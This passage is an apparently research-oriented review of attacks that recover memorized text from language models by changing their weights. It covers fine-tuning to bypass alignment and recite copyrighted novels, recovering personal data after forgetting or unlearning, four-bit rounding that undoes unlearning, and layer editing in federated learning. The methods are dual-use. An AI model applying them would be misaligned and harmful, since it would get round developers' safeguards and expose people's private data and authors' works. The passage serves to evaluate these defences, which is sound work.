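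Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best on text that was in the original training data, because such text restores the model's access to what it memorized. Their experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Woolf's and Murakami's writing was probably in the training data, but it also differs from machine-written stories in style. A model that has learned to write like a literary novelist is more likely to choose Margaret Atwood's wording than one that has learned to write like a story generator, whether or not the fine-tuning text was in its original training data. Fine-tuning on novels published after the model's original training ended would separate the two explanations, since these novels have the literary style but cannot have been in the original data.

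Under either explanation, an adversary could fine-tune on public-domain novels, which are free and would not be flagged by a service that screens uploads for copyrighted text.

### What alignment does to memorised text

If training on Woolf or Murakami makes a model recite Atwood, the model must have kept Atwood's text throughout alignment. This is the main evidence for the claim that alignment hides memorised text without removing it. To make the claim precise, let c be the probability that a model responds to a request by reciting at all, and p_z the probability that it gets passage z right once it does. The chance of extracting the passage is then

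$$P(z) = c \times p_z$$

Alignment hides the passage if it lowers c and removes it if it lowers p_z. Suppose p_z is 0.2 and alignment reduces c from 0.5 to 0.0001. The passage then appears in one output in 50,000 instead of one in ten, although the model stores it as well as before. Fine-tuning that restores c will bring back every passage hidden this way at once, including those by authors who do not appear in the fine-tuning data. This is roughly what happened in the Murakami experiment.

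Testing the claim properly requires the same model before and after alignment, which OpenAI and Google do not provide. Meta publishes both versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues compared three stages of that model. Before alignment, coverage reached 92.0%, with a longest block of 2,680 words, presumably joined from several outputs. Coverage of the tested books ranged from 10.5% to 24.5% after alignment, and from 49.7% to 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

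Some of these scores must consist of short matches, and the aligned model's lowest score is about what chance alone produced in the other experiment. But the case for hidden text does not depend on the coverage metric. Murakami's novels do not contain 425 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale*, so GPT-4o must have stored that passage before fine-tuning began, and alignment clearly did not remove passages like it.

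Fine-tuning recovered most of the original Llama model's coverage, but not all of it. Alignment may have erased or weakened the model's memory of some passages, or training on Murakami may have only partly restored its tendency to recite. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. It does suggest that fine-tuning mainly restores access to text the model could recite before alignment, and it gives no sign that fine-tuning lets the model recite more than the original could.

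The fine-tuning attack is less useful where the unaligned model is available, because anyone who wants memorised text from Llama 3.1 405B can download the unaligned version instead. The public has no such version of GPT-4o or Gemini, so paying for fine-tuning is one of the few ways around their alignment. Fine-tuning does not remove every safeguard, because companies can also check a model's output with separate software. The tuned Gemini model often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it would have quoted, which lowered some of its scores.

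Prompting is the other way to get around alignment, and for some models it may be enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already produced 77% of the first Harry Potter novel without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can hardly add much there. It probably matters more for OpenAI's models, since GPT-4.1 refused to continue after one chapter of the same novel, although GPT-4.1 is a different model from GPT-4o.

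## Recovering personal data and unlearned text that prompts no longer reach

A model may stop reciting something it has memorised for reasons other than alignment. Later training can overwrite the memory as a side effect, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer can also try to erase it with an unlearning method, for instance after someone asks for their data to be deleted. In both cases, the model then gives mostly wrong answers when prompted for the data. Several groups have shown that a small further change to the weights can bring much of it back. It is hard to tell whether the model has recovered a memory or guessed well, especially with email addresses, which are often predictable from a person's name.

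### A few genuine records restore others

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has a few genuine records from the training data, perhaps from an earlier leak, and wants the rest. In their Janus attack, the attacker writes each known record as a plain sentence, such as "The email address of John Smith is" followed by the address, and fine-tunes the model on these sentences for two or three passes. The attacker then starts the same sentence with another person's name and lets the model finish it.

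To test this, they trained GPT-2 models on collections containing personal data and then on Wikipedia articles, until the models could hardly reproduce any of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on 30 genuine records. These are the results for the largest model, with 1.6 billion weights:

| Data sought | Records tested | Recovered before | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses in the Enron archive | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
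| The same, without Enron's own addresses | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in European court cases | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The 35% figure is a poor measure of memorization. Many Enron addresses follow a simple rule, such as john.smith@enron.com, and a model that learns the rule can produce addresses it never memorized. On a smaller GPT-2 model, fine-tuning on a single record was enough to recover 15% of the addresses. When all the fine-tuning examples were Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the model's answers were Yahoo addresses. The social security numbers are better evidence, because a model can't infer a nine-digit number from a username. The attack recovered about 34 of them, compared with one before.

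Prompting did worse on the same models. Giving the 774-million-weight GPT-2 the 100 tokens before each Enron address recovered 0.04% of the addresses. Putting genuine records in the prompt as examples recovered up to 18%, compared with 32% for fine-tuning on 20 records. Before the Wikipedia training caused forgetting, examples in the prompt had worked about as well as fine-tuning, so changing the weights had an advantage only afterward.

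Chen and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on ten genuine records, and then recovered 699 of 1,000 Enron email addresses. Prompts designed to get past refusals produced an address 83% of the time, but never the right one, so refusals were not the main obstacle. But most of the wrong addresses were not Enron addresses, and a prompt that supplied the company's domain might have done better.

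They did not report running the attack on a version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-2 that had never seen the addresses. Their closest test used Llama 2 7B, whose developer had tried to exclude sites full of personal information. After fine-tuning on 100 Enron records, it answered with an address 98% of the time and got none right. If the rule alone were enough, it should have guessed some correctly. This suggests that much of GPT-3.5's score came from memory, although Llama 2 may simply have been worse at learning the rule.

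They explain the recovery by proposing that forgetting mostly damages the end of the network. They compared how the smallest GPT-2 model represented pairs of names and addresses after learning them, after the Wikipedia training, and after the attack. The representations stayed similar in most layers but changed in the last one, and fine-tuning on 0.1% of the records largely restored them. This fits the recovery results, but the comparison averages over many pairs, so it cannot show that any particular address survived.

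### Using the model's own guesses

An attacker who downloads a released model may not have even ten genuine records. *Sleeping Secrets* describes an attack called ReGap that uses the model's own guesses instead. The attacker only needs to know what kind of data to ask for and what an answer looks like.

The attack first asks the model for the email addresses of a list of people, taking one greedy answer and five random samples for each name. It discards answers that are not in the form of an address. It then scores each remaining answer y to a question q by its average loss per token under the unchanged model:

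$$\ell(q,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

The attacker trains a new LoRA adapter on the 50 answers with the lowest loss, which are the ones most likely under the model. The attacker never checks whether any answer is correct.

The researchers tested this on 3,000 addresses from the Enron archive. They trained each model on the addresses and then on Wikipedia text, and measured how many of 100 target addresses it still produced. The table gives averages over three runs. The last two columns give the results after the attacker trains the model on 50 randomly chosen guesses, or on 50 genuine records as in Janus.

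| Model | Before | ReGap | Random guesses | Genuine records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 40.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 53.3 | 50.3 | no matched run |

Recovery rose by 6 to 21 addresses per hundred. These models had retained far more than those in the Janus experiment, since they still produced between 21 and 55 of the addresses when simply prompted. Choosing the most likely guesses helped a lot on two of the GPT-2 models but hardly at all on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-1.7B. Genuine records worked better on every model, by nearly 40 addresses on OPT.

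### When training on other examples helps

*Sleeping Secrets* addresses why training on guesses about some people might help a model remember others. It gives a condition under which an update based on other examples lowers the loss on the unknown targets.

Let L_T be the average loss on the targets and g_T its gradient at the current weights θ. Let g_S be the gradient of the average loss on the attacker's examples. One training step moves the weights by −ηg_S. The change in the target loss is the sum of its slope along the way:

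$$L_T(\theta - \eta g_S) - L_T(\theta) = -\eta\int_0^1 \nabla L_T(\theta - t\eta g_S)\cdot g_S \, dt$$

If the slope stayed constant, this would equal −η g_T·g_S. Suppose instead that the gradient can change by at most β times the distance moved. At point t of the step it then differs from g_T by at most βtη‖g_S‖, and integrating this error gives

$$L_T(\theta - \eta g_S) \le L_T(\theta) - \eta\, g_T\cdot g_S + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|g_S\|^2$$

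The target loss is therefore certain to fall if

$$g_T\cdot g_S > \frac{\beta\eta}{2}\|g_S\|^2$$

The two gradients must point in sufficiently similar directions, and the larger the step, the more closely they must align. If they have the same length, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed βη/2. The examples don't need to share a name or an address with the targets to meet this condition.

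The condition covers a single plain gradient step, while actual fine-tuning takes many steps with a more complicated update rule. A lower loss also does not guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.40 and the next most likely token has 0.35. If training raises them to 0.41 and 0.45, the loss on the right token falls, but greedy decoding now picks the wrong one.

Training on a model's own output does not automatically produce a useful gradient either. If the attacker samples complete answers exactly in proportion to their probability and trains on all of them, the expected gradient of their log loss is zero:

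$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\left[-\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)\right] = -\sum_y P_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta P_\theta(y)}{P_\theta(y)} = -\nabla_\theta \sum_y P_\theta(y) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. ReGap avoids this by taking greedy answers, sampling at a low temperature, and filtering. In the experiment on OPT's own output, the reward model served the same purpose.

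The researchers afterwards used the true addresses to measure the alignment on GPT-2 Medium. The cosine with the target gradient was 0.805 for genuine records, 0.633 for guesses chosen by an earlier version of the selection rule, and 0.029 for random guesses. Yet training on random guesses raised recovery from 42 to 53, so the alignment at the start of training evidently explains only part of the effect.

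### A model that never saw the addresses

The main alternative explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model better at guessing. Guessing is plausible on this benchmark because the researchers derived each person's name from the address, so that alice.smith became Alice Smith. To check, they trained another GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left out the 100 targets throughout. This model got 13 of the addresses right, which shows how many a model can guess.

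They then attached the adapters from the original attack to the copy, without retraining them. The model that had once been trained on the targets went from 42 to 63, while the copy stayed at 13 in every run. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that fine-tuning recovers something the model learned earlier. One weakness is that the attack produced the adapters for the first model, so they may fit the copy less well. The mismatch is probably small, since the two models' training differed by only 100 of 3,000 records, but running the whole attack on the copy would have shown whether it affected the result.

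Other tests suggest that the adapters restore the model's ability to answer questions about a person's address, rather than teach it who has which address. The addresses themselves seem to come from the earlier training. When the attacker asked only about invented people, recovery still rose from 42 to 57.3, although none of the guesses contained a target address. Shuffling the names among the training questions left the average at 63. A generic question that named nobody produced no gain, and neither did questions in Chinese.

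ReGap worked only when the addresses followed a pattern. In one test, the researchers paired invented names with random 12-character addresses. The model could recite 95% of these at first and 1% after the Wikipedia training, and ReGap left the figure at 1%. On a set without Enron's own addresses, an earlier three-round version of the attack raised recovery only from 46.0% to 46.7%, while using genuine records raised it to 80.7%. The model therefore still held many of those addresses, but its own guesses were not good enough to recover them.

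Prompting was a weak baseline here, since adding five genuine examples to the prompt lowered recovery on GPT-2 Medium from 42% to 6.7%. An additional test on GPT-2 Large partly allows a fairer comparison, with repeated sampling. That model gave 29 of 100 addresses with greedy decoding, but its sampled guesses already included 49 to 51 correct answers before the weights were changed. ReGap then reached 84. An attacker would not know which sampled guesses were right, so tampering still helped, but by less than the rise from 29 to 84 implies. The test also did not include a copy of the model that had never seen the addresses.

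### Relearning what a developer removed

Deliberate unlearning starts with a forget set, the text to remove, and usually a retain set, the text on which the model should keep working. The usual methods minimise a combination of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Gradient ascent raises the ordinary loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and lowers their probability relative to a reference model. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if its developer had retrained it without the forget set, which is usually too expensive.

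Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning on related text that lacks the answers can undo unlearning. In one test, they trained the small model Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about ten invented authors, unlearned this material by gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the model on questions that mentioned only one book by each author. When asked for the authors' other books, the model gave a correct title in up to 40% of cases. A Phi-1.5 model fine-tuned only on the single-book questions never did, so the titles must have come from the original training. When unlearning was lighter, the success rate exceeded 70%.

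The researchers also tested whether verbatim text could be recovered. They made Llama 2 7B memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on machine-written facts about the main characters. The facts contained none of the excerpt. When the model was given the first half of each of 15 passages of 80 words, its continuations were again much closer to the original than they had been after unlearning, and some reproduced it word for word. The test was small and used text that the researchers had deliberately made the model memorise.

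Hu and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simpler experiment. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, and then unlearned the lists. Unlearning lowered the probability of each name but apparently left the link between the two intact. When they retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony", the probability of "Mark" rose as well. If the pair had occurred seven times in the lists, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of retraining. With three occurrences the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. A private detail that appeared only once may therefore be much harder to recover this way than a line from a famous novel.

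Later papers dispute how much loosely related text can recover. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several relearning sets on the same benchmark of invented authors. Indirect text recovered little, and a mixture of the forget and retain sets recovered the most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to syntax rather than to the shared subject matter that Hu and colleagues emphasised. The ReGap tests fit that view fairly well, since questions about invented people worked if they had the right form.

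Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompting and tampering on the same unlearned models. The unlearning was meant to remove specialist biology knowledge, not memorised text. They tested 65 models, covering eight unlearning methods, with five attacks on the input and six on the weights or internal activations. The method with the best overall score reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 70% to 26%, where guessing scores 25%. The best input attack raised accuracy to only 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning could undo the leading methods within 16 steps.

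This wide gap between tampering and prompting may not hold for private text. Some of the fine-tuning data were biology papers from the forget set, which could have retaught the models part of the material. Recognising the right answer among four is also much easier than producing an address or a paragraph.

### Rounding the weights to four bits

Rounding the weights to fewer bits requires no training and no data. It normally makes recitation less likely, but unlearned models are an exception. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They then gave each model the opening of a passage and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matched the original.

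| Model | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Harry Potter, full precision | Harry Potter, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retained text | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

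The retrained model is the negative control. Rounding did not raise its score, so the text that reappeared in the unlearned models must have been in their weights. On the news articles, the two models unlearned with a retain set scored almost the same after rounding as the rounded original, so rounding had undone nearly all of the unlearning. Across the methods that protect other abilities, rounding raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained from 21% to 83% on average. The zeros for gradient ascent alone do not show successful unlearning, because that model also scored zero on questions about the text it should have kept.

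Zhang and colleagues trace the effect to how little unlearning moves the weights. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If unlearning changes a weight by less than the step, the original and the unlearned weight often round to the same value. For a weight at a random point between two rounding boundaries, a change of size d < Δ leads to a different value with probability

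$$P(\text{different}) = \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

In the paper's example, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at four bits and about 1.56 at eight. A change of 0.5 changes the rounded weight 2% of the time at four bits and 32% of the time at eight. This fits the finding that rounding to eight bits hardly affected the unlearned models. More careful rounding methods, which adjust the weights using sample text, did not preserve the unlearning.

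Later tests mostly confirm the finding. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tried seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Rounding the weights to four bits brought forgotten content back, but rounding them to eight bits did not. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

For personal data, though, rounding may not be the best attack. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rounding alone recovered little unlearned private information. How the attacker picked tokens from the model's output mattered far more, and some of the best results combined the two.

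### Why some unlearning holds

One way to make unlearning survive rounding is to move the weights further. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For the version of NPO in the table, this cut the rounded model's Harry Potter score from 66.0 to 0.0, but its score on related material it was meant to retain also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With one version of gradient ascent, the same change reduced the model's accuracy on general factual questions to zero.

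A newer method appears to avoid most of this problem. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the unlearned model scored 5.8 on the news articles and 0.9 on the books after rounding, compared with 20.1 and 14.0 for rounded models retrained without the text. The unlearned model reproduces the text less well than a model never trained on it, so it has probably learned to avoid the text, whether or not it has also forgotten it. The rounding results don't establish whether this avoidance would survive relearning.

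Relearning depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, hence the title *Distance Is Not Enough*. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation. Most methods separate the forgotten text from other text along a few dominant directions in the model's internal representations, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes along minor directions mostly persist, so the paper proposes a method that makes both kinds of change.

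The evidence on NPO looks contradictory. ReGap barely increased recovery from two versions of GPT-2 Medium unlearned with NPO. Recovery rose from 71.0% to 71.3% in one and stayed at 32.0% in the other. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with NPO also leaked the least after relearning on a tenth of the forget set, whereas leakage rebounded in models treated with RMU, a method that scrambles the representations in a single layer. But NPO failed Zhang and colleagues' rounding test when combined with a retain set, and Hu and colleagues reversed it using facts about Harry Potter. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research in which NPO left the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights are enough to undo the unlearning.

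Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the attacks. ReGap trains the model on the answers it already ranks as most likely. NPO has made the correct answers unlikely, so training on those guesses does little to recover them. The researchers did not try genuine records on the NPO models, although these had recovered many addresses that ReGap missed elsewhere. The result therefore shows only that NPO resists a weak attack, and the addresses may still be in the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* shows that test settings matter too. With one common optimiser, relearning recovered nothing from any model, so that test cannot show which unlearning method is better.

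A model can also resist recovery attacks because it no longer works properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little after relearning because their general behaviour had already collapsed. An evaluation therefore has to report both how much the attacker recovers and how well the unlearned model still works.

Many privacy evaluations do not include tampering. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested defences on models fine-tuned with financial texts and German hospital records. Unlearning and preference training generally balanced limiting the leakage of personal names with performing the main task more consistently than other defences did. But the tests assumed an attacker who can only send prompts. A hospital that releases the weights of such a model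 would need to repeat the tests after relearning and after four-bit rounding.

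## Editing selected layers in federated learning

The relearning and rounding attacks start from a finished model. In federated learning, an adversary who takes part can alter the shared model while the other participants are still training it. The adversary also receives copies of the model from different stages of training and can edit them in private. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of editing, mainly on GPT-2, Gemma 2B (a small open model from Google) and BERT (an older model that fills in missing words). The best attack on Gemma recovered 142 of 200 planted secrets, but weight editing accounts for only part of this success. An earlier preprint, *FLTrojan* (2023), covered only GPT-2 and BERT and gave slightly different figures.

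### One participant among a hundred

In the main experiment, 100 participants fine-tuned a text-completion model over 700 rounds. In each round the server picked 20 of them at random and sent them the current model. Each trained it on their own data and returned the new weights, and the server averaged these in proportion to the amount of data behind them:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i d_i\,\theta_i$$

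Here d_i is the number of examples held by participant i, and d is the total. This method, called federated averaging, shares weights but not gradients, which makes attacks that rebuild text from gradients harder to use.

Between one and ten of the participants were victims. Their data were mostly Wikipedia text but included the canaries, which contained invented phone numbers, card numbers, email addresses or postal addresses. The adversary was another participant, who wanted secrets of a certain type from anyone who had them. In some versions of the attack, the server gave the adversary a victim's weights before averaging but still followed the training protocol.

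In the paper's preprint, the adversary saves a copy of the model from every round, but the published version limits this to rounds the adversary takes part in. However, the published version's storage estimate still counts all 700 rounds. With random selection, a single adversary would receive about 140 copies, about 28 of them straight after a round that included a given victim.

The timing matters because memorization of the victims' data fades. Rashid and colleagues tracked the exposure of the victims' secrets over 200 rounds. It was high in rounds when a victim took part, then declined until the next such round. After round 650 the server picked no more victims, and exposure kept falling. Averaging dilutes the effect of a victim's data on the weights, and later rounds partly overwrite it. Prompting copies of the model from the victims' rounds therefore recovered more secrets than prompting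 the final model, even without any editing.

### Which layers move

To choose which weights to edit, Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ordinary English sentences and, separately, on sentences containing secrets. They then measured how far each layer l had moved from its pretrained weights:

$$\delta^{(l)} = \left\| W^{(l)}_{\text{after}} - W^{(l)}_{\text{before}} \right\|$$

Training on ordinary sentences changed the weights in all layers by similar amounts, while training on sentences containing secrets changed the feed-forward networks in the last few transformer layers much more than the rest. Gemma, BERT and Llama 2 showed a similar imbalance.

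The likely cause is that the text is unusual, not that it is private. A model cannot predict a card number from general knowledge of English, so training has to change the weights to fit the digits. Product keys or medical jargon should have a similar effect. The attack relies on this similarity, because it uses invented secrets to learn how training on real ones changes a model.

The attack used the layers whose weights changed most, 18 in GPT-2 and 20 of 164 in Gemma. Gemma has only 18 transformer layers, so "layer" here evidently means a single block of weights.

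This is much less precise than the localisation methods aim to be, since it shows where a type of text changes the model and not where any particular secret is stored, but it may still be enough for an attack. When Rashid and colleagues varied the number of edited layers in GPT-2, recovery peaked at 18 with one edit and 22 with the other and then declined, while predictions of ordinary text got worse. They did not report editing the same number of randomly chosen layers, which would have shown how much the selection contributes.

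### Spotting the victims' rounds

An adversary without the server's help has to work out which saved copies came from rounds that included a victim. The adversary first makes two reference models by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 1,622 jokes and, separately, on the same jokes plus 100 invented secrets (500 in the preprint). For each reference model and each saved copy, the adversary then lists how far every selected layer has moved from its pretrained weights, which gives 18 numbers per list for GPT-2.

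The adversary then compares the lists with t-tests. A t-test checks whether the average difference between two lists is large relative to its variation. In the paired form, with average difference D̄, standard deviation s and n layers, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The adversary flags a copy if its list differs significantly from the jokes-only list but not from the list for jokes plus secrets. For example, if the selected layers moved by 0.3 on average for jokes alone, 0.7 for jokes plus secrets, and 0.65 in the saved copy, the adversary would probably flag the copy. The test is rough because failing to find a difference between two lists of 18 numbers is weak evidence that they are alike.

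The paper reports that, with a single victim, the test found 86.3% of the rounds in which the victim took part (recall), and 82.4% of the rounds it flagged had the victim (precision). Flagging rounds at random would give a precision of about 20%, because one victim would take part in only about 20% of rounds.

With ten victims, recall was 91.1% and precision 79.0%, which is less impressive than it looks. If the server picks participants at random, the share of rounds with at least one victim is

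$$1 - \binom{90}{20}\Big/\binom{100}{20} \approx 0.905$$

An adversary who skipped the test and flagged every round would then have a precision of about 90% and a recall of 100%.

All twelve percentages in the paper's results for this test are whole multiples of 1/700, after rounding. This is odd because recall divides by the number of true victim rounds and precision by the number of flagged rounds, so the two should rarely share a denominator. At least one of them may be mislabeled.

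### Pushing the weights further

The simpler edit, selective weights optimisation, assumes that the difference between a flagged copy and the jokes-only model contains the memory of the secrets, and enlarges that difference. Let W₀ be the weights of a selected layer in the flagged copy, W_ref the same weights in the jokes-only model, and W the edited weights. The adversary maximises the dot product

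$$J(W) = (W_0 - W_{\text{ref}})\cdot(W - W_{\text{ref}})$$

Calculating this requires no private text. Its gradient with respect to W is W₀ − W_ref, which never changes, so J has no maximum and the edit goes on in the same direction until the adversary stops it. After k plain gradient steps of size η, the weights are

$$W = W_0 + k\eta\,(W_0 - W_{\text{ref}})$$

For example, a layer might have two weights, (0.50, 0.50) in the jokes-only model and (0.58, 0.49) in the flagged copy. The difference is (0.08, −0.01), and J starts at 0.0065. If kη is 0.5, the edited weights are (0.62, 0.485). The difference is now (0.12, −0.015), 1.5 times as large, and J has risen to 0.00975.

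Rashid and colleagues actually used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. When the gradient is constant, every weight moves by the same amount, however small its original difference. If both weights in the example move by 0.04, they become (0.62, 0.45). The first difference grows by half, while the second, which may have been little more than noise, becomes five times as large. This probably explains their observation that the edited layers did not keep the original pattern of large and small changes.

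The shared model learned from Wikipedia text and the reference model learned from jokes, so the difference between them contains more than the secrets. Enlarging it also enlarges whatever differs because of the two kinds of training text.

### Learning what secrets do to weights

The other edit, weights transformation learning, trains a separate neural network to predict how secrets change a model. The adversary fine-tunes several copies of the pretrained model on ordinary text and several more on ordinary text plus invented secrets. The network M learns to turn the selected weights of an ordinary copy, w_r, into those of a secret-bearing copy, w_s. With the usual squared error, its training would minimise

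$$\sum_k \left\| M\!\left(w_r^{(k)}\right) - w_s^{(k)} \right\|^2$$

The adversary then runs the flagged copy's weights through M. Suppose the two weights average (0.50, 0.50) in the ordinary copies and (0.57, 0.48) in the copies trained on secrets. M might learn to add about (0.07, −0.02), and would then change the flagged copy's weights from (0.58, 0.49) to about (0.65, 0.47). The flagged copy has already learned from secrets, so M in effect repeats the change that this training made.

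M is trained without the victims' data, so it cannot supply any digits of a real card number. It can only make the flagged copy more like a model trained on secrets in general, and any real digits must come from what that copy already stores. This learned map still recovered more secrets than the simpler edit throughout the main experiments, possibly because M learns which changes are consistent across several pairs of models, whereas the simpler edit enlarges every difference in a single pair.

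In a separate check on GPT-2, both edits made the model much better at predicting sentences containing secrets but hardly changed its predictions of ordinary sentences. The small effect on ordinary sentences matters most for edits made during training, because the other participants would notice if the shared model stopped working.

To edit the model during training, the adversary averages the copies flagged so far and applies one of the edits to the result, giving a model G_A. When the server next picks the adversary, the adversary mixes G_A with an honest update G_L and returns

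$$G_{LA} = \alpha G_A + (1-\alpha)G_L$$

This restores the victims' earlier influence on the shared model, where that influence would otherwise have kept fading. If participants hold equal amounts of data, each one's weights make up a twentieth of a round's average.

### How many secrets each step adds

The table shows how many of the 200 canaries each version of the attack recovered. The GPT-2 and BERT counts use the learned map.

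| Model | Edits after training | Edits during training | Edits during training, with the server's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 125 | 137 | 142 |
| GPT-2 | 111 | 124 | 139 |
| BERT | 88 | 95 | 110 |

The preprint gives 109 instead of 111 for GPT-2 with edits after training. Its other two GPT-2 counts are the same.

A canary counts as recovered if any of the three best outputs from a beam search contains the exact secret. In eight examples printed in the paper, greedy decoding found two of the secrets, while the top beam-search output found six. Allowing three guesses favours the adversary, who in practice would not know which of three card numbers was genuine.

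Much of the total could be recovered without editing. Rashid and colleagues report that editing after training improved on unedited copies from the victims' rounds by 15% to 18%. They appear to mean percentage points of the 200 canaries, because elsewhere they describe a rise from 11 canaries to 24 as 6.5%. On that reading, editing added 30 to 36 canaries. Unedited copies would have yielded about 75 to 81 on GPT-2 and 89 to 95 on Gemma, so editing raised recovery by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. If anything, this comparison slightly understates the gain, because the unedited baseline used the server's true list of victim rounds, while the attack had to rely on the t-tests.

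A small test outside federated learning gives the cleanest measurement of the edits' effect. Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text with 200 canaries and prompted the same finished model before and after editing. They extracted 11 canaries from the unedited model, 24 after the simpler edit and 32 after the learned map. Because the underlying model was the same each time, this nearly threefold rise cannot come from choosing better copies. Even with the learned map, 168 canaries were not extracted. The adversary took only three guesses per canary, and the test does not show how many more canaries could have been extracted from the unedited model with, say, 30.

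General fluency cannot explain the increase, because the canaries are mostly long numbers and made-up addresses that a model could hardly guess. A few are easier to guess, such as a patient's blood-sugar result of 6.2%.

A membership inference test on BERT suggests that the edit acts partly on the format of the text. The test set contained the 200 canaries and 200 similar sentences with different secrets, which the model had never seen. Editing after training raised the number of canaries that the test correctly identified as training data from 69 to 99, and the number of unseen sentences that it wrongly identified from 62 to 74. The edit therefore made the test more likely to flag any sentence of this kind, but the increase was larger for sentences the model was trained on.

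Editing during training recovered another 12 canaries on Gemma and 13 on GPT-2. These gains may not come from the edit alone, because the adversary also keeps returning old copies from the victims' rounds to the shared model. Rashid and colleagues did not report a run with unedited copies. The server's help added 5 canaries on Gemma and 15 on GPT-2, but these gains may not come from the edit alone either. A victim's own weights hold more of the victim's data than the average of 20 participants does, and would probably leak more even without editing.

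Two other experiments suggest that repeated training on the secrets matters more than editing. In one, the server made the victims take part in every round, without any weight editing, and the final GPT-2 model leaked 164 canaries. In the other, the server also kept sending the victims their own previous weights instead of the shared average, so they trained repeatedly on their own data, and the count rose to 174. The best edited version leaked 139. However, both experiments require a server that breaks the training protocol, whereas any participant could edit a saved copy of the model.

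Rashid and colleagues also tested *Decepticons*, an earlier attack in which a malicious server sends out altered weights and reconstructs text from the updates it receives. It recovered 137 canaries on GPT-2 and 42 on BERT. The abstract's claim that the new attack outperforms those by stronger adversaries is therefore right for BERT. On GPT-2, a participant without the server's help recovered 124 canaries, fewer than *Decepticons*, and a participant with the server's help recovered only slightly more than *Decepticons*.

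### Real emails and known openings

Invented canaries may be easier to recover than real secrets, which have less regular wording. Rashid and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on emails from the Enron archive, in which they had identified 125 private passages by hand. Editing after training added little to the number recovered from unedited copies. Editing during training raised recovery on Gemma by about ten percentage points over editing afterwards, and with the server's help the attack recovered 80 of the 125 passages.

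The Enron result is more relevant to the question of tampering than the higher canary counts. Editing after training is the only version of the attack that doesn't alter training, so it is the fairest test of whether changing the weights brings out text the model already holds. It hardly did so with real emails. One plausible explanation is that the invented secrets used to prepare the attack resembled the canaries more closely than they did Enron's emails.

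The Enron archive is also public, so the pretrained models may have been trained on some of the passages before the experiment. Rashid and colleagues wrote the canaries by hand to rule this out, but they could not do the same for real emails. Prompting the pretrained models for the 125 passages before fine-tuning would have shown how many they could already reproduce.

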